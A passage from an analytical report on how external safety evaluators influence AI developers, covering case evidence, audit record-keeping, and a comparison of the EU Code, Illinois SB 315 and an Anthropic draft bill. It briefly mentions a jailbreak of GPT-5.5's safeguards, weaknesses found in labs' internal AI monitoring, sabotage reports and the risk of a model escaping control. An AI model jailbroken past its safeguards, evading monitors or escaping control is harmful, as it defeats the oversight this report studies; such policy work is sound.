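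METR could still have influenced the first filing. It finished its assessment on October 29, and Anthropic had to read the full report to decide what to redact. The publication dates don't show when Anthropic's executives learned of METR's findings, or whether the findings were new to them.

Both organizations also examined much of the same internal data, so they could have reached similar conclusions independently. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. If progress kept accelerating, Anthropic would have reached its threshold with or without an outside assessment.

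Anthropic was also about to sell shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the November 10 amendment set a price range for an offering of up to $64.4 billion. A company selling shares has a legal incentive to disclose important risks, since investors could sue over an omission. METR's report might have strengthened that incentive by making the acceleration public. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to see Anthropic's internal drafts from before and after it received METR's findings.

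The announcement could lead to changes in safeguards. According to Playtech.ro, the policy calls for measures including wider monitoring of AI activity, stronger security and more testing. But even if Anthropic adopted all of them, how much could be credited to METR would depend on what the company would have done without METR's report.

### From corrected text to release decisions

The public record contains better evidence of small changes than of large ones.

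| Effect | Best-documented case | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected text | Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Whether they affected any later decision |
| Better tests | OpenAI's corrections to its gpt-oss experiments | Whether the old tests would have led to a different rating |
| Patched weaknesses | METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring | Whether the companies fixed them |
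| Changed safeguards | OpenAI reworked GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's jailbreak | Whether the final version resisted the attack |
| Changed release decision | No clear case | Whether unpublished findings have delayed or stopped releases |

Safety evaluations may have changed a release decision in late September 2026, when OpenAI held back a new model after it performed poorly in them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) mentions the decision in one sentence, without identifying who ran the evaluations. If OpenAI ran them itself, the case shows that testing can delay a release, but it is not evidence about the influence of external evaluators.

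The US government got Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in June and OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 later that month. These were the most consequential interventions on record, but it is unclear whether a specific finding by CAISI or another evaluator prompted either one. Because the government has leverage over developers, these cases are also weak evidence of how persuasive test results are by themselves.

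The lack of a formal external assessment from Apollo Research evidently did not prevent Anthropic from releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not overrule a warning, because Apollo had not found that the model was dangerous.

The burden on the developer probably explains part of the pattern. An employee can correct a sentence in a few minutes, while delaying a model can lose customers to a competitor. Developers and evaluators are therefore more likely to want the same remedy when it places little burden on the developer. Timing matters too, because a review that starts after release can still lead to corrections in a report but can no longer delay the launch.

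A developer may also fix a problem without changing its launch date. OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5 might have prevented more harm than a short delay with unchanged safeguards would have. Counting only canceled or postponed releases would miss that benefit.

### Why the rate of influence is hard to estimate

Evaluators' confidential advice could be changing many of developers' safety decisions or almost none. Nobody outside the companies knows how many findings evaluators have reported privately, so the known changes can't be compared with a total. CAISI, for example, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had not said what developers did in response.

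The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose developers act on 30 of evaluators' 100 recommendations. If the public learns of 80% of those 30 but only 20% of the other 70, it will see 24 successes and 14 failures, an apparent success rate of 63% instead of the actual 30%. Secrecy can also bias the figure downward. If developers usually fixed flaws quietly to avoid admitting them, while evaluators publicized the advice that developers ignored, evaluators would look less influential than they are.

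The share of recommendations that developers adopt overstates an evaluator's influence when the proposals they would probably reject are never made. OpenAI's 14-day rule for the gpt-oss review excluded demanding proposals, which developers would presumably have been more likely to reject. An evaluator may also leave out advice that it expects a company to ignore.

Recommendations also differ in importance. If OpenAI had adopted all but one of METR's 17 suggestions, and the one it declined was the only one that might have changed its rating of the model, the adoption rate would have been 94% even though the review had no effect on the main decision.

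The hardest problem is finding out what a developer would have done anyway. If a company had already planned 20 of the 30 changes in the example, the evaluators caused only 10. Both sides may misjudge this in good faith, because companies tend to remember their own plans and evaluators their own advice.

A useful record would start with the developer's intended decision, dated and sealed before the developer saw the evaluator's findings. The evaluator would then log every finding and recommendation, and its urgency. The developer would record its response, its reasons and any change to its original plan, and the evaluator would check whether the promised changes were made. The log would also need to cover abandoned evaluations, or companies could make their record look better by ending evaluations that were going badly.

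The two sides could publish most of this after the model's release. For findings too sensitive to describe, they could report the type of problem, its severity and whether the developer fixed it. A trusted third party could hold the full log and check the published totals against it.

Even this record would not always show whether an evaluation caused a developer to change its plans. The cause might instead be a competitor's launch or a discovery by the developer's own staff, so the developer would need to log those events too. It might also write a lax initial plan to look responsive later. Comparing its plans across several models could expose this, particularly if it also sealed plans for models that no outsider tested.

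## Legal duties to admit evaluators

Few laws require a developer to keep such a log, or even to let an evaluator in. Where one does, a developer that refuses risks a penalty, which lowers its disagreement payoff. In the earlier example, Nash's rule split a gain of 10 equally when neither side had an alternative to a deal. If a law fines the developer 4 for refusing, the two sides together are 14 better off with a deal than without one. Each gets half of that 14, so the evaluator ends up with 7 and the developer with 3.

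An evaluator gains this advantage only if the developer has to deal with that particular evaluator. If the developer can comply by hiring any of several evaluators, it can turn one down without being fined, and the evaluators may still compete to offer the easiest terms.

The wording of the duty also affects how much access a developer offers. If a law requires "adequate" access, the two sides will bargain over what counts as adequate. Suppose a developer saves 3 by offering shallow access and would pay a fine of 10 if a regulator successfully challenged it. If the developer puts the chance of that at 20%, the expected fine is only 2, so it offers shallow access. A precise rule, such as a minimum number of days, might raise the chance to 90% and the expected fine to 9, which is more than the developer saves. But a precise rule can become outdated, and it gives the developer no reason to offer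 more than the minimum.

### Three texts compared

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm, contains the most detailed duty in Europe. In the US, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first law to require yearly audits. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026, which Politico obtained. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarizes the bill's main clauses.

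| | EU Code | Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Final since July 2025; voluntary way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Private draft |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Developer | Unclear from press accounts; evaluators must register with the Commerce Department |
| Who pays | Developer supplies computing power and other resources; no specific rule on fees | Developer; payment cannot depend on the result | Developer may pay; payment cannot depend on the result |
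| What the developer must show | The model, relevant information and, where appropriate, its internals | Materials "reasonably necessary" for an audit of compliance | Its models and the company itself, periodically; details unclear |
| Who sees the result | The EU's AI Office, through the developer's report | The public and state officials, with redactions | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours, if the danger is imminent |
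| What follows a bad result | More safeguards and a new assessment, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | No automatic consequence; the attorney general can seek fines for violations | The Commerce Department can ask a judge to suspend the model |

### The EU Code

The Code describes access in the most detail. Evaluators should get, "as appropriate", a model's activations, gradients and chain of thought, along with the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. Developers may not store or analyze evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. This addresses the risk Bucknall and colleagues described, that a developer could learn the secret tests.

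The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. A developer that allowed ten would not automatically breach the Code, but it would have to argue that ten were enough.

The Code lets a developer skip external evaluation in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, it must, among other things, score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, so a model that advances the frontier should not qualify. But the reference model may never have been externally evaluated itself, because it may have been on the market before the Code appeared.

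The other exception applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days (separate from the 20 days for testing). The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that wanted this exception could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, so the AI Office would need to check the terms as well as whether a search took place.

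The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator that gets much of its income or computing power from one developer might not qualify.

In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting described the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. A developer can therefore decline to sign and show compliance another way. The experts had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine these companies from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Whether the threat of fines improves access depends on the AI Office having enough experts to recognize an inadequate evaluation. The experts who led the drafting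 wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York law. Capitol News Illinois (2026), however, reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

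The auditor checks compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so a company could set lax thresholds and pass by following them. The law guarantees access to "materials", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but does not specify testing time, model internals or versions without safeguards. The audit therefore resembles METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports more than AISI's attempts to break a model's safeguards.

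Developers may require auditors to work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The law does not expressly let the auditor say whether a redaction was material, a right METR has at Anthropic. State officials can also request the report, subject to the same permitted redactions.

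The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to commission an audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. For any company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A public finding of noncompliance would probably do more damage than the fine. The audit requirement does not stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad report.

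### Anthropic's draft bill

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the law overrode confidentiality agreements, a developer could not use one to keep such a finding from the government.

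Few of the findings described so far would clearly meet that standard. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold would not, because METR still considered the risk low. Neither would Apollo's decision that it could not assess Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator that hoped for repeat business would also have a strong reason to describe a serious danger as less than imminent.

Only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. That would weaken the informal leverage the US government gained from the Fable 5 shutdown. In the earlier example, a developer granted the government early access as long as it thought refusing added more than a 6% chance of losing its product. If a judge had to agree first, the developer might estimate a lower chance and refuse.

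The draft would also override state rules on third-party audits, presumably including the Illinois requirement. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent if the draft counts as a strong federal law, which its critics dispute.

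On November 5, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that would require an assessment every six months by government-licensed evaluators. Bullock (2026) had also objected to state preemption in an earlier House draft, arguing in *Congress Should Do Something* that it made an otherwise good framework harmful on balance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, penalties under that earlier draft could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost 30 times the Illinois maximum for a first offense.

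### How strict a test must be

A mandatory test can still attract developers with unsafe models if they have a good enough chance of passing by luck. Stephen Bates and others studied this problem in work on principal-agent hypothesis testing, where a regulator tests a product that its maker knows more about than the regulator does.

Suppose a developer knows its model is unsafe. It pays *C* to be tested, gains *R* if the regulator approves the model, and passes by luck with probability *a*. Testing deters it only if

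*a* × *R* ≤ *C*

If approval is worth $1 billion and the test costs $10 million, the chance of passing, *a*, must be at most 1%. At 5%, the developer would pay $10 million for an expected $50 million. If approval were worth $10 billion, the limit would be 0.1%.

The probability that an unsafe model passes has to be calculated over all the attempts included in one fee. Five independent attempts with a 1% chance each give a 4.9% chance of passing at least once, so a developer that got five attempts for one fee would find an unsafe model worth submitting.

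A fine of *F* for failing allows a less strict test, because the limit on *a* becomes (*C* + *F*) / (*R* + *F*). In the example, a $1 million fine raises the limit only from 1% to 1.1%, while a $300 million fine, which is 3% of a $10 billion turnover, raises it to about 24%. These calculations assume that failing the test triggers the fine, but neither the EU Code nor SB 315 provides for such a fine.

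It would be hard to show that a real test meets the 1% limit, because nobody has 300 independent examples of dangerous frontier models. An evaluator would need to try the test on about that many models known to be unsafe, and pass none, to be about 95% confident that the true rate of passing unsafe models was below 1%.

The rule also assumes that the developer needs approval. None of the three texts requires a passing grade for release, so a developer could fail and still earn most of *R*, losing only the value of a clean report. If a clean report were worth $50 million in extra sales and the audit cost $2 million, a test with *a* of at most 4% would deter an unsafe developer from seeking the report, but it would not keep the model off the market.

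### Developers that mix their models

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to cases with many kinds of unsafe model and results more varied than pass or fail. The paper assumes that the regulator sees only a system's outputs. The regulator offers licenses whose value depends on those outputs, and a developer pays a fee to enter the market. The regulator wants every compliant developer to expect a profit and every noncompliant one to expect at most the fee back, even from the license that suits it best.

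They prove that this is possible only if the noncompliant results form a closed, convex set, which statisticians call a credal set. In practice, a random mixture of noncompliant models must also count as noncompliant.

A checklist can violate this condition. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse at least 75% of dangerous biology requests and at least 75% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses all of the biology requests but only 60% of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that answers each request with one of the two models, chosen at random with equal odds, refuses an average of 80% of both kinds and passes without having improved either model.

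Changing the value of the licenses doesn't solve the problem. Each license assigns a value to each piece of evidence, so the mixture's expected payoff is the average of A's and B's. If neither A nor B can recover its fee, the mixture can't either. But an honest model that refuses 80% of both kinds produces the same evidence as the mixture, so it couldn't recover its fee either. The regulator must either admit the mixture or exclude the honest model. The EU Code, which names four kinds of systemic risk, could have the same problem if it became a set of separate pass marks.

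The result applies to a regulator with only black-box access. An evaluator that could inspect the developer's systems might notice that two models were answering the requests. Singh and colleagues tested their method on problems of fairness and misleading correlations in data. Their theory assumes that developers respond rationally to expected profits. Their work is better suited to finding loopholes in a proposed rule than to predicting how a particular company would behave.

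### Weak rules, scarce evaluators and lost candor

One objection to mandates is that a weak rule can leave people less safe than no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen when a developer sells a general model to a specialist company that adapts it.

In a simplified version of their model, each level of safety in the final product brings in 4 units of revenue, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the number of levels it adds. Without regulation, each adds one level, so the product reaches level 2 and each company earns 3. If the law requires the specialist to reach level 1.8, the developer can add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist, which still makes a small profit. The developer's earnings rise to 3.6, but the product's safety falls to 1.8.

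Well-placed rules can also help in the same model. If the law required the developer to add 1.1 levels and the specialist to bring the product to 2.2, each would earn about 3.2 and the product would be safer than without regulation. The EU Code, SB 315 and Anthropic's draft all regulate developers directly, so the backfiring result does not count against them. A similar problem could arise if developers cut their own testing, expecting auditors to catch the flaws. The Code guards against this by requiring external evaluations in addition to internal ones.

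A second objection is that too few people are qualified to do the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of evaluators as small and closely connected to the developers' own staff. If a duty takes effect before the pool grows, developers may hire auditors who know the paperwork better than the models. SB 315 requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but a large accounting firm could meet that requirement by recruiting a few.

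The number of specialists needed may be manageable. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and each model needs a team of five for 20 business days on each of the Code's four risks. That comes to 12,000 working days a year, or about 55 full-time people. Finding 55 people who can test frontier models well would be difficult, but much easier than staffing a new profession. Yearly audits and continuous work inside companies would need more people.

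A legal duty could also help the field grow. During the drafting of the EU Code, the think tank interface argued for external assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for an evaluator had failed, partly because certainty about demand would encourage new evaluators to enter. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date in Illinois gives the field about a year and a half to prepare.

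The third objection is that companies might be less forthcoming with evaluators if their answers could support a fine. The law might then discourage the kind of candor Anthropic showed when it answered more than two dozen questions from METR about its sabotage report and disclosed that an automated scan had partly failed. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear that embedded evaluators will uncover improprieties with legal consequences. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less in them.

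Lawmakers can reduce these effects by setting minimum contents for the frameworks, so that companies can't avoid fines by writing vague ones. They could also specify that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the EU Code does. Protecting employees who speak to evaluators would help too. The whistleblower clause in an earlier version of the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covered disclosures to state and federal authorities and to certain colleagues, but did not list outside auditors. Companies subject to a yearly audit could still invite METR to examine questions that the law doesn't cover, although their lawyers might become more cautious about what it published.

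Voluntary candor also has limits, because the company decides when it ends. OpenAI gave investigators fuller transcripts of the Hugging Face incident only after the investigators noticed gaps. A legal right to the transcripts might have made staff more guarded in conversation, but it would also have given the investigators more material to check.

### Auditors that developers fund but do not choose

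SB 315 bans payments that depend on an audit's result but lets developers choose the auditor, so auditors still have the incentive to please the client that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers fund evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), expert bodies approved by a public or nonprofit overseer, would carry out the evaluations. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the IVOs. Neither the developers nor the IVOs would have a role in running it.

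The closest precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies and is funded by fees that companies must pay by law. Since 1992, drug companies have similarly paid fees toward the government's review of their products. By contrast, Meta financed its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. The board still relies on Meta for additional funding.

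The proposal also deals with vague access rules. Before testing, an IVO would record its questions, methods and the evidence it needed, and the overseer would judge whether its requests were proportionate. A developer that objected would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The IVO could also conclude that it had too little evidence, and would have to disclose what was missing, so withholding information would no longer help a developer get a clean report. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

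If evaluators were assigned, a developer couldn't reject a strict one in favor of a lenient one, so the penalty for refusing access would strengthen the bargaining position of whichever evaluator it was assigned. But the administrator would gain the power to choose evaluators, which developers now have, and a government could appoint people who favored domestic companies or particular views of risk. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the overseer from political changes and government salary caps. They also warn that a system built only around catastrophic risks would neglect harms from everyday uses of AI.

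States have so far been more willing to approve independent verification organizations (IVOs) than to require their use. A California law passed in September 2026, SB 813, lets organizations apply for official status but does not require developers to hire them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five IVOs, in which companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives developers a reason to agree to an evaluation but does not penalize those that refuse. The incentive should appeal most to companies that expect to pass, so those that most need an evaluation may not take part.

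A compulsory fund would need stronger legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills through June 2026 and found that modest laws close to existing industry practice had passed, while the strictest proposals had failed. Illinois then went further by requiring yearly audits, but it let developers choose their auditors.
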